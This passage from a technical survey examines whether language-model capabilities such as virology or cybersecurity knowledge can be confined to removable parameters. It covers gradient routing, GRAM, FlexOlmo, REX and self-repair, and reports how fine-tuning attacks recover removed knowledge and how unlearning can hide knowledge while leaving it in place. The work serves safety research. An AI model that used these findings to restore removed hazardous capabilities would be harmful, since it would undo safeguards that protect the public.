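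A finished standard model was also trained further with document pools, on 50 billion tokens. It scored 38.8% on MMLU with 32 experts, against 41.4% for EMO, and 32.1% with 8 experts, against 36.1% for EMO. Some of the modularity can therefore be added late, but most of the benefit at small sizes came from training with pools throughout.

### What a sufficient group leaves open

EMO's kept experts are sufficient for their subject, given the attention layers, embeddings, output layer and shared expert, which stayed in place in every test. The experiments don't show that the kept experts are necessary. Even if keeping only the 32 best biology experts in each layer barely reduces performance, the other 96 may still be able to answer biology questions. They include the experts ranked just below the cut, and there are three times as many of them. The shared parameters may also hold some of the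 biology, since they helped process every biology document.

The groups must also overlap. Wang, Bhagia and Min chose a group of 32 experts for each of 16 MMLU categories. That makes 512 places for a layer's 127 routed experts, so each expert belongs to about four groups on average. Deleting the physics group would therefore remove experts that other groups use, probably including those for mathematics and engineering. The groups could avoid overlapping only if they had about eight experts each, and at that size EMO lost nearly 7 points on MMLU.

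A pool has to process every token in its document, including the prepositions and punctuation, so each pool needs basic language ability as well as knowledge of its subject. That ability must come from the shared parameters, from experts that belong to many pools, or from copies in different pools. If it comes from shared parameters or copies, it would survive the deletion of any one group. The standard model seems to keep it in experts that selection by subject easily misses. When asked how much longer one boy slept than another, the standard model's eight-expert version repeated the number 2005 endlessly, while EMO's eight-expert version answered correctly.

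One of EMO's failures supports the idea that its groups of experts are specialized. On MMLU's "other" category, which holds questions that fit no subject, small EMO groups did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch. The EMO paper interprets this as evidence that capabilities are localized, and leaves the category out of its averages. The losses of 1 and 3 points therefore apply only to tasks with a recognisable subject, and a task that draws on many subjects needs more of the model.

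The direct test of removal would block EMO's router from using one subject's experts and measure how much performance drops in every subject, with random groups of the same size as a control. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest, as future work, switching off the groups tied to gambling or adult content in products for children and restricting access to biomedical ones. Other researchers plan for removal from the start, either by adding removable experts to hold chosen knowledge or by confining what the model learns from chosen data to chosen parameters during training.

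## Can training confine a capability to chosen parameters?

Training can confine much of what a language model learns from chosen texts to chosen parameters. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting those parameters left the model about as weak on the subject of the texts as a model that had never trained on those texts. The model still had some knowledge of the subject, because the remaining parameters kept the general competence used in every subject.

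EMO formed its groups of experts without labels. In most of the methods below, developers label the texts on a subject, such as virology, and decide in advance where in the network the model may store what it learns from them.

### Data filtering as the standard of comparison

Data filtering means removing the texts on a subject before training begins. The model can't contain anything from texts it never trained on, so researchers judge other methods by how close they come to filtering.

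With data filtering, a developer who wants one model with advanced virology for a vetted laboratory and another without it must train twice, because each training run produces one fixed set of capabilities. Filtering also depends on accurately identifying the texts to remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that caught 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Using it meant discarding more than 8% of the training data.

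### One step on a biology text and one on a general text

Ordinary training on a text adjusts every parameter that helped make the prediction, according to that parameter's gradient (how steeply the loss rises as the parameter increases). *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to choose which parameters are adjusted for each text. The method multiplies the gradients by a mask, usually 1 to allow an update and 0 to block it. The mask does not affect the prediction.

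For a single weight w, the simplest version is

w ← w − η · m · ∂L/∂w

where η is the learning rate, m is the mask and ∂L/∂w is the gradient.

A toy model with a general weight g and a biology weight b predicts g + b. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for each weight is the prediction minus the right answer. In this example, g is 0.2, b is 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.1. The right answer is 1 for biology texts and 0.5 for general texts.

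On a biology text, the model predicts 0.3, so both weights have a gradient of −0.7. Ordinary training would raise each by 0.07. With gradient routing, the mask for the general weight g is 0, so g stays at 0.2 even though it contributed to the prediction, and only b rises, to 0.17.

On a general text, the version that Shilov and colleagues use switches b off. The model predicts 0.2, the gradient is −0.3 and g rises to 0.23, while b does not change because it played no part in the prediction. This step trains the general weight g to work without b, as it must after b is deleted.

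If these two steps alternate for long enough, the general weight g and the biology weight b both settle at 0.5. Deleting b then lowers the biology prediction from 1 to 0.5 rather than to 0, because b learned only what g did not supply.

Cloud and colleagues first tried the method on a small network that compresses an image of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and then rebuilds it. They used the digits 0 to 4 to train only the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 to train only the other 16, with a penalty that kept the numbers small. They then trained a separate network to rebuild all the digits from the second half alone. It rebuilt 5 to 9 but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. A network trained on only one set of digits normally learns a code that also works for the other set, so restricting the training digits would not normally produce this separation.

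### Absorption

Developers can't label every relevant text, so the method is most useful if unlabelled texts on the subject also train the designated parameters. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. They saw it in a 303-million-parameter language model. Wherever the next token was "California", they let gradients pass through only one dimension of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, that dimension was also closely aligned with the tokens for Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento, whose gradients they had not restricted.

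They suggest that absorption happens in three steps. Labelled texts first build useful features in the designated parameters. Those features then reduce the network's errors on related unlabelled texts. Because less error is left to correct, training pushes the rest of the network less strongly to learn the same features.

The toy model illustrates the last step. Late in training, the general weight g is 0.5 and the biology weight b is 0.4 when an unlabelled biology text arrives. No mask applies, so both weights are active. The model predicts 0.9, and g rises by 0.01. If the same text slips past the filter in a filtered model, there is no biology weight, so the model predicts 0.5 and g rises by 0.05, five times as much.

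Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They assigned Spanish to one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer. After training, they measured how strongly new stories would change each set of parameters without masks. Spanish stories would mostly have changed the Spanish parameters, and English stories the general parameters. But the general parameters responded almost as strongly to Spanish as to English, so gradient size does not fully explain why they learned so little Spanish.

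The researchers measured how little Spanish ability remained after the deletion by estimating how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to train on to do as well. In one run, 20% of the Spanish stories, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model matched an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. This percentage, called leakage, is 100% by definition for filtering, which leaves all the unlabeled Spanish in the training data. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% in the 64-million-parameter model when up to 40% of the Spanish had no label, and it was higher in smaller models. Two languages are probably an easy case, though, since Armstrong and colleagues found that ordinary models already use separate neurons for them.

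Absorption also works for behaviour. Cloud and colleagues trained a simulated agent to walk to either a diamond or a ghost on a small grid, although they wanted it to go only to the diamond. They could see which target it had reached in only some of the runs, and in those they updated only the part of the network assigned to that target. With labels for 5% of the targets, the diamond part alone did about as well as other training methods did with 30%.

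Routing single words was less selective in a larger language model. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens, including "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to a small part of the first eight feed-forward layers of a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Deleting that part raised the loss by 1.69 on biology texts from the WMDP benchmark and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so it damaged the model's general competence as well as its knowledge of virology. The researchers repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text, then retrained it on two biology examples. Its loss remained 0.18 higher on biology and 0.03 higher on web text. The lasting effect was therefore much smaller than the initial one, but it was specific to biology. Leaving the 20 tokens out of the calculation only reduced the biology increase from 0.18 to 0.17, so the effect extended beyond those tokens.

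### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues' version, Selective Gradient Masking, calculates all the gradients normally, then discards those of the general parameters. Cloud and colleagues had blocked gradients at the neurons' activity, which also disturbed the updates to earlier layers and let the weights that carry the neurons' output keep learning.

The main test used a 254-million-parameter model and 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. An existing classifier had sorted the articles by topic, and biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. The researchers assigned biology to one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer. They compared this model with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, and the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

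They converted each loss into a compute penalty. A penalty of 40% means that an ordinary model would have reached the same loss with 40% less computation. The aim is a high penalty on biology and a low one on everything else.

| Method | Biology (%) | Medicine, chemistry and environment (%) | General topics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| Selective Gradient Masking, after deletion | 99 | 38 | 5 |

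The masked model did worse on biology than even the strictly filtered model, although it had trained on every article. Absorption is the likely reason. Articles on medicine contain biology, which a model trained with the weak filter learns. In the masked model, much of that biology went into the parameters that the researchers later deleted. The 38% penalty on related subjects shows that the model also lost some knowledge of medicine and chemistry. The filtered models have negative penalties on general topics because they used the computation saved by skipping biology to train on more text about other subjects.

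The researchers then retrained each model on biology until it matched an ordinary model. This took 350 steps after Selective Gradient Masking, 350 after strict filtering, 325 after weak filtering, and only 50 after RMU, an unlearning method that corrupts a finished model's internal activity on the unwanted texts. The masked model may have resisted retraining partly because it was slightly worse overall. When the researchers stopped training the filtered models early, so that all the models had the same loss on general topics, the masked model took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered one.

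A removable block is most valuable if the model works well before the block is removed. In the main version, the penalty on biology was already 85% before the deletion, so the model had never learned biology properly. A looser version let biology texts also update the embeddings and the weights that carry the neurons' output. Its biology penalty was 30% before the deletion and 88% after it, so its biology block was useful, but the removal was slightly less complete than in the main version.

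### GRAM: one training run, sixteen settings

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a method for keeping both versions of a model. GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, adds a small group of neurons to every feed-forward layer for each restricted subject. The output of a layer is

h_out = Σ mᵢEᵢ(h_in)

where E₁ is the large general network, which is always on, and the other E's are the added modules. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. Unlike a mixture-of-experts model, GRAM has no router, and the developer sets the switches.

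When the model trains on a virology text, the general network and the virology module make the prediction together. Training always updates the virology module, but it updates the general parameters, including the attention layers and embeddings, only with a chosen probability. On general texts, training always updates the general parameters. A randomly chosen module is sometimes on too, so that the model learns to work both with and without modules.

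Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio:

compute ratio = L⁻¹(ℓ) / L⁻¹(ℓ_base)

L(s) is the loss of an ordinary baseline model after s training steps, and L⁻¹ gives the number of steps the baseline needed to reach a given loss. ℓ is the loss of the model under test, and ℓ_base is the baseline's final loss. A ratio of 0.5 means that the model predicts a kind of text as well as the baseline did halfway through training. Small differences in loss can produce large differences in the ratio. For example, if the baseline's loss fell in proportion to s⁻⁰·¹, a model with a loss 5% above the baseline's final loss would have a ratio of 1.05⁻¹⁰, or about 0.61.

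The first experiment used a 26-million-parameter model and two million children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics had their own modules, and the other 44 counted as general. The researchers compared GRAM with filtering and four other methods. LoRA trains a model on general data only, freezes it and then trains a small low-rank change for each topic, in the same W + BA form that Fu and colleagues used. Full fine-tuning also starts from a model trained on general data, but trains a complete copy for each topic. MaxEnt, an unlearning method, trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible on unwanted texts. DEMix gives each domain its own expert. The table shows compute ratios.

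| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after retraining on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM was almost indistinguishable from filtering in all four columns. But a removed topic still scored 0.77, because most of what a model needs to predict a story about aliens also appears in stories about other things. In one sample, a boy hears a strange whirring outside his house. He finds a small glowing alien when the alien module is on and tiny robots in the fields when it is off, and the story is equally fluent in both cases.

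For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens on each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialized code. They processed general scientific papers the same way as the restricted ones so that the modules would not simply learn the format of a paper. Each module was a tenth as wide as the general network.

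GRAM and LoRA both came close to matching filtering on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects. Fine-tuning on about half a million tokens of a removed subject brought back little with GRAM or LoRA but mostly undid MaxEnt. In example sentences, removing a module raised the loss mainly on technical words such as "viral" and "fission" and hardly changed it on ordinary words, as expected if the modules held the specialized knowledge and the general parameters held the language ability.

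Four modules that can each be on or off give sixteen settings from one training run, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each setting. With all four modules on, the model predicted virology as well as it did with only the virology module on, although it had never trained with more than one labelled module at a time. Combining all the LoRA adapters made predictions worse on every subject. The reported results cover the settings with no module, one module or all four, so any claim about the ten settings with two or three modules is an extrapolation.

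The shape of the added block seems to matter little. In 100-million-parameter models, Roland and colleagues replaced the added neurons with low-rank changes, kept the GRAM training rules, and got nearly the same results. The separation came from controlling which texts updated which parameters.

### What happens at larger scale and with missing labels

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. GRAM, LoRA and filtering gave similar results at every size. As the models grew, the compute ratio on the removed subjects fell and fine-tuning recovered less. The researchers suggest that small models improve on any subject mainly by learning language in general, while larger ones also learn details that only texts on the subject can teach.

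Roland and colleagues caution in a summary of the work that the larger models are still better at the removed subjects, despite their lower ratios. This absolute performance matters more than the ratio for judging the risk of misuse. The ratio compares each model with a baseline of the same size, and the baseline improves quickly as size increases. A large model with a ratio of 0.4 may therefore predict virology better than a small one with a ratio of 0.7.

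The trend is also less certain for the largest models. The researchers ran the 2- and 5-billion-parameter models only once, and at 5 billion parameters GRAM did unexpectedly well on the subject it kept. They attribute this to a change in how they combined gradients from different batches.

GRAM had its clearest advantage when the researchers removed the labels from half of the training data in tests on models with 400 million parameters. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled texts as general, so the general parameters learned the restricted subjects from them. GRAM trained on these texts with every module on. Its compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA, and its ratio on general text was 0.96, against 0.99 for filtering. Absorption could again explain this, though Roland and colleagues have not tested it directly in GRAM. They also had to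 make the modules much smaller to get this result. They removed the labels at random, while a real classifier would tend to miss particular kinds of text, such as descriptions of a dangerous method in unusual terms.

### How much the general parameters still learn

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM's general weights as frozen while the model trains on virology. In the experiments, Roland and colleagues froze them only some of the time, because freezing them throughout made the model worse. They measured this trade-off on the children's stories.

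| Share of restricted batches that update the general parameters | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| All | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Letting the general parameters learn from every text improved performance on all topics, including those the model was supposed to lose. When the general parameters learned from none of the restricted texts, the ratio on removed topics was still 0.69. The model had learned that much from the general stories alone, which no mask on the restricted texts could prevent.

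The main experiment on children's stories used a share of 30%, and the 800-million-parameter models used 50%. In the larger models, Roland and colleagues also drew batches from the restricted subjects at three or four times their rate in the data mix, so the general parameters had at least 1.5 times as many updates from virology as in ordinary training. Yet deleting the module removed about as much virology capability as filtering the data did. The most plausible reason is that the virology module was on during all those updates and had already corrected most of the virology-specific error.

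The modules can also take over general work. When no module was ever on during training on general texts, the model scored 0.98 on general stories with all modules off but only 0.87 with one on. When a module was always on during that training, the general parameters came to depend on the modules, and the score with all of them off fell to 0.79. Having a module on part of the time kept the score at about 0.93, whether or not a module was on during testing.

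### Experts trained apart and joined afterwards

Another approach is to train a separate expert on each body of data. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) replaced every feed-forward layer with eight experts, one for each domain, including medical papers, court opinions and Reddit comments. During training, a label on each document determines which expert processes all its tokens. Gururangan and colleagues report that removing an expert restricts the model's access to that expert's domain. Cloud and colleagues describe the result as an approximation of a model that was not trained on that domain. The attention layers and embeddings still learn from every domain.

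DEMix has no absorption because only one expert per layer takes part in each prediction during training. When Cloud and colleagues tested it on children's stories, some of the stories about forests had no label, and these trained the general expert. Deleting the forest expert made the model better at forest stories, because the general expert had trained on far more text. DEMix also did badly in GRAM's comparison. It has no general network that is always on, so each expert must learn basic language for itself, and the experts for rare topics had too little text to do so.

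Branch-Train-MiX (2024) trains copies of one model, each on a different domain. It then turns the copies' feed-forward layers into experts, averages all their other layers, and trains the combined model on data from every domain so that the router learns to choose among the experts (Fanì and Ersoy, 2026, *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models*). That last step can spread the influence of each domain's data through the whole model, so deleting an expert doesn't guarantee that its data's influence is removed.

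Fanì and Ersoy avoid joint training by calculating the router directly from the models' activity on labelled data. An expert's contribution to the averaged layers can then be subtracted exactly. If D models have an average θ and the unwanted model has parameters θ_d, the new average is

θ_new = (Dθ − θ_d) / (D − 1)

Suppose three expert models have the values 1, 2 and 6 for one attention weight, so the average is 3. Removing the third expert gives (3 × 3 − 6)/2 = 1.5, the average of 1 and 2. The combined model is then the same as if that expert had never been included, though it keeps any knowledge of the expert's domain that was already in the original shared model.

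Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, make removal simpler by freezing the shared parameters. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on public web text, froze it, and then trained seven experts separately, one each on news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. Each expert trained alongside the frozen public model, which keeps the experts compatible with one another. Because the shared parameters never change, deleting an expert removes everything the model learned from that expert's data.

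When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model wrote worse news articles, and its other abilities hardly changed. However, the expert had added little to the model's news writing. The public model, whose training data excluded documents classified as news, already scored 76.0 for news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full model.

A capability can also remain in another expert after the data is cleanly removed. On programming tests, the public model scored 1.1, the model trained further on code scored 21.0, and the model trained further on mathematics scored 15.8. Deleting the code expert would probably leave FlexOlmo with much of its programming ability. Shi and colleagues did not test this, but Han and colleagues found that code and arithmetic share many neurons, which also suggests it.

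Keeping the data separate can lower performance. A version of FlexOlmo with four experts averaged 47.8 over eight groups of tests. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same computation and 51.5 with twice as much.

### Untested conditions

No one has reported using GRAM on a frontier model. Anthropic has not used it in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. The largest model in the experiments had 5 billion parameters.

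Roland and colleagues also haven't worked out how to instruction-tune a GRAM model, which means training it further to follow requests. They say this could strengthen or erode the separation. If the virology module is on during that training, the general parameters may learn virology from the example answers or come to depend on the module. If the module is off, it may not work well with the retrained model.

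Almost all the evidence also comes from measuring how well models predict the next token. A large rise in loss on virology papers suggests that a model would be less help to someone planning an experiment, but none of the GRAM experiments tested this. The fine-tuning attack used about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the capability, even from a filtered model.

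Some subjects may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate. The Wikipedia experiment showed this problem on a small scale, as deleting the model's knowledge of either biology or medicine also removed some of its knowledge of the other. Cybersecurity may be even harder to separate, since finding a flaw in a program takes much of the same skill as writing programs.

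## Does deleting a block of parameters delete the capability?

Usually not. Deleting a block removes what only that block supplied, and language models tend to keep much of what a capability needs in other parameters. The common inference has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model uses block B when it exercises capability C.
2. Deleting B lowers the model's score on C.
3. Deleting B hardly lowers its other scores.
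4. Therefore, the model without B no longer has C.

All three premises can be true while the conclusion is false. They show that the model's normal performance on C depended on B, but not that the remaining parameters can't do C or relearn it with a little training. The inference fails if those parameters hold the same knowledge, or if other components make up for the loss. It also fails if the knowledge is still there but suppressed, or if the model can work out the answer or find it in the prompt.

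### Moving knowledge into removable experts

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces REX, a method that tries to make a capability removable by deleting a block of parameters, even after the model has been trained. GRAM and Selective Gradient Masking confine knowledge while a model first learns it, whereas REX starts from a mixture-of-experts model whose hazardous knowledge is already spread through its parameters. It moves as much of that knowledge as possible into new experts, then deletes them.

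Jin and colleagues applied REX to three open-weight models, Intern-S2, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, once for biosecurity and once for cybersecurity. They scored the results with the WMDP test, on which guessing scores 25%.

The researchers first counted how often the router picked each expert on hazardous texts and on general ones. In every layer, they copied the eight experts with the largest difference. Intern-S2 has 256 routed experts in each of its 40 layers, so the copies add 320 experts to the existing 10,240. The researchers kept the originals but scaled them down (by half in Intern-S2) so that they would compete less with their copies.

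Training then continued on both hazardous and general texts. Hazardous texts updated only the copies, and general texts updated only the original experts, with the copies switched off. Both kinds of text updated the router, and extra penalties pushed it to send hazardous tokens to the copies and general tokens elsewhere. The attention layers, embeddings and shared experts stayed frozen. The researchers expected the original experts to forget the hazardous material, because those experts now trained only on general texts.

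### What deletion alone removed

After this training, Intern-S2 scored 79.4% on the biology part of WMDP. Deleting the copies lowered its score to 64.3%, so it kept 72% of its margin above chance (39.3 of 54.4 points).

The loss was specific to the copies. When Jin and colleagues kept the copies and deleted eight randomly chosen original experts per layer, Intern-S2 averaged 78.9% over five random draws, almost the same as with no deletion. This is a fairly weak control, because a typical expert handles few biology tokens and the copies handled most of them. Deleting experts that handle an equally large share of the tokens in another subject would be a stricter test.

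The table shows the WMDP scores for all six cases, in percent.

| Model and subject | With the copies | After deleting them | Share of above-chance score left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 81.8 | 62.9 | 67 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 79.4 | 64.3 | 72 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 76.2 | 70.2 | 88 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 43.2 | 56 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 57.9 | 45.1 | 61 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 49.6 | 48.1 | 94 |

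The three models clearly used the copies, which received 65% to 76% of the routing weight on biology texts, depending on the model. Yet the models could still answer most of the questions without them.

One reason is that the attention layers, embeddings and shared experts never changed, so they still contribute whatever they contributed to biology before REX. The original experts also lost less of their biology ability than the researchers had hoped. With only the rule about which texts update which experts, Intern-S2 scored 68.4% after the deletion, and the additional mechanisms lowered that by about four points. After the deletion, the router still picks eight experts for every token, so it replaces deleted experts with the next ones in its ranking, which can include the originals they were copied from.

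Selective Gradient Masking faces less of this problem because it applies from the start of training, before the general parameters have learned the material.

### Other components can take over

A network can still perform a task after losing the component that contributed most to it, because later components change their output to compensate. Researchers call this self-repair.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual statements. They tracked the predicted token's logit, which is its raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities. When they ablated one layer, a later attention layer often raised the logit more than before, and some late feed-forward layers that normally lower it lowered it less. At the middle layers, these changes together made up for about 70% of the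 drop in the logit. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't explain the redundancy.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing for single attention heads, in several families of models and on ordinary text. They measured it as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct contribution to that logit. If a head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. The amount of repair varied greatly from prompt to prompt, and sometimes the model overcorrected, so the logit rose after the ablation. Possibly 30% of the repair came from normalization, which divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the other contributions are divided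 by a smaller number and end up larger.

Because of self-repair, ablation can miss both the component that normally does a task and the ones that replace it. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026, *Conditional Co-Ablation*) studied how GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads help write the name. The logit of "Mary" normally exceeds that of "John" by 2.57, and ablating all three heads changed this margin by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

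Gong and colleagues proved that measuring components one at a time in the intact model cannot always distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They therefore measured how much each remaining head's ablation effect grew after they removed the three main heads. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this measure scored 0.941 at identifying the known backups, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. The score fell to about 0.40, worse than guessing, when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage.

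The word "backup" suggests that something switches on after the damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components were working all along. They studied models judging whether statements were true, and varied the strength λ of the signal in the one or two neurons that did most to carry the verdict. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it is gone, and at −1 it points to the opposite verdict. A later neuron's contribution to the correct verdict followed a straight line:

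E(λ) = own + γλ

Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. In the intact model, the neuron contributes −2, so it opposes the verdict. When an ablation removes the signal, it contributes +1. The neuron follows the same rule in both cases, but an experimenter who looked only after the ablation would think it had begun to compensate. Of the 81 later neurons and directions tested in four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were of this opposing kind. Rushing and Nanda had thought a single explanation unlikely. Ahmad and colleagues make a good case for one, but they chose components that write words related to truth and falsity, and most of their evidence comes from one task.

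All four studies measured single predictions, such as a name or a verdict, so they don't show how much of a subject like virology would survive by this route. But they do show that a small drop after an ablation is weak evidence that the component was unimportant. The REX results can't show how much of the surviving score came from self-repair and how much from knowledge stored outside the copies.

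### What the cleanup added and fine-tuning took back

After the deletion, Jin and colleagues ran a cleanup with the unlearning method RMU, changing only expert weights in three early layers, including those of the shared experts. On Intern-S2, the biology score fell from 64.3% to 29.6%, close to chance. Most of that fall did not depend on REX's deletion. The same cleanup lowered the score of the original Intern-S2, without any added experts, from 83.4% to 33.3%.

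The paper's headline figure is a 48.4-point drop on Qwen3.5 after the cleanup, from 80.8% with the copies to 32.4% without them. Before the cleanup, deleting the copies lowered the score by only 18.9 points. Jin and colleagues take the larger drop as evidence that the copies store the knowledge, since putting them back restores the score. But this may instead work by letting the router send most biology tokens around the experts that the cleanup damaged, which makes the knowledge in later layers usable again. The parameters outside the copies scored 62.9% by themselves before the cleanup, so much of the knowledge must have been there.

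Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models on the same 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with the life-science material removed. For REX, they put the copies back during fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards. The table gives the WMDP biology score in percent before and after fine-tuning.

| Method | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 → 84.0 | 83.4 → 84.5 | 78.9 → 78.8 |
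| RMU as an independent baseline | 44.1 → 78.3 | 37.4 → 82.0 | 29.2 → 60.8 |
| REX, fine-tuned without the copies | 32.4 → 63.0 | 29.6 → 64.6 | 33.6 → 55.7 |
| REX, fine-tuned with the copies, then deleted | 32.4 → 42.8 | 29.6 → 55.0 | 33.6 → 41.3 |

REX resisted fine-tuning much better than the unlearning methods that edit a model in place. On Qwen3.5, REX's score rose by about 10 points, while the score for RMU, the strongest of the nine baselines before fine-tuning, returned almost to the original model's level. REX did less well on Intern-S2, where its score rose by 25 points and ended with about half of the original model's above-chance score. In cybersecurity, REX ended between 27% and 34%, but the original models had scored only 51% to 59%, so there was less capability to remove.

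When the researchers fine-tuned REX models without the copies, the biology scores of Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 returned to 63.0% and 64.6%, close to the 62.9% and 64.3% that deletion alone had left. For these two models, fine-tuning seems to have undone all of the cleanup's effect but none of the deletion's. Gemma 4 was an exception, ending at 55.7%, well below its 70.2% after deletion alone.

Someone who downloads the released model does not have the copies, so any fine-tuning they do is closer to the third row of the table than to the fourth. Jin and colleagues attribute the better result in the fourth row to the copies absorbing whatever the model learns about the subject during fine-tuning. The copies may also have reduced the training pressure to repair the damaged experts. In that case, the low score would partly reflect suppression that lasted only because nothing had counteracted it.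 Fine-tuning the final model again after the deletion would distinguish the two explanations.

### The cost to neighbouring subjects

Removing the capability also damages some legitimate knowledge. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the questions on MMLU. After deletion and cleanup, Intern-S2's accuracy on these subjects fell from 88.7% to 68.2%, while its accuracy on the other subjects fell from 84.4% to 83.2%. Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 lost 20 and 22 points on the ten subjects. Fine-tuning recovered some of the loss, bringing Intern-S2 back up to 76.8%.

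Most of this loss does not show up in an overall average. The abstract reports that MMLU changes by less than 3 points on Qwen3.5, but that figure compares the model with and without the copies. Compared with the original model, MMLU fell 5.2 points, from 82.4% to 77.2%.

The cleanup did not cause this loss of accuracy, since applying it to the original Intern-S2 left accuracy on the ten subjects at 85.8%, although the WMDP score fell to 33.3%. Jin and colleagues conclude that the cleanup by itself only suppresses answers to the test, while deletion removes neighbouring knowledge along with the target. Their conclusion is consistent with the fine-tuning results, and it means that a developer who wants deletion to last may have to accept a model that is less useful to medical students.

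### Unlearning a single expert

In *SEUF* (2024), Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues had already tried a narrower form of removal in mixture-of-experts models, editing one expert without deleting it. They first applied standard unlearning methods to Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. One method, gradient ascent, trains the model to make worse predictions on the unwanted texts. It lowered Qwen's WMDP score from 41.9% to 29.5%, but also lowered its MMLU score from 59.8% to 33.9%.

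During unlearning, the model began sending the unwanted texts to different experts. The loss on those texts rose as intended, but much of the damage was to experts that had little to do with the subject, and the relevant experts became less active. Zhuang and colleagues call this "fake unlearning". Freezing the routers did not prevent it, because each router takes its input from earlier layers, which were still changing.

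SEUF picks the expert with the highest average routing weight on the unwanted texts, updates only that expert and its router, and adds a penalty that keeps the expert active. With gradient ascent, Qwen's WMDP score fell to 29.9% and its MMLU score stayed at 50.1%. The method changed only 0.06% of the model's parameters.

The random control is evidence against taking that small number as a sign that one expert held the knowledge. With RMU, editing the chosen expert lowered Qwen's WMDP score to 25.4%, and editing a random expert lowered it to 35.1%. The random expert presumably held little of the hazardous knowledge, yet editing it removed about 40% of the above-chance score. On DeepSeek, editing the random expert lowered the score slightly more than editing the chosen one (to 27.2% against 28.6%). On a second benchmark, editing the chosen expert worked better in both models. Corrupting an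 expert can disrupt every later layer that receives its output, so the score can fall even if the knowledge is stored elsewhere.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, object that editing one expert leaves the knowledge in the other experts that normally handle the subject. They explain that unlearning tends to change the routing because one small matrix decides which experts run in a layer, and changing it is the easiest way to lower the score. In two models with 14 and 30 billion parameters, they constrained the router to keep choosing the same experts for ordinary text. A test for knowledge left in the bypassed experts recovered 11% with standard unlearning and 3% with the constraint. Hiding knowledge instead of removing it is a particular risk in mixture-of-experts models, because an expert can keep its knowledge after the router stops choosing it.

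### When the answer comes from somewhere else

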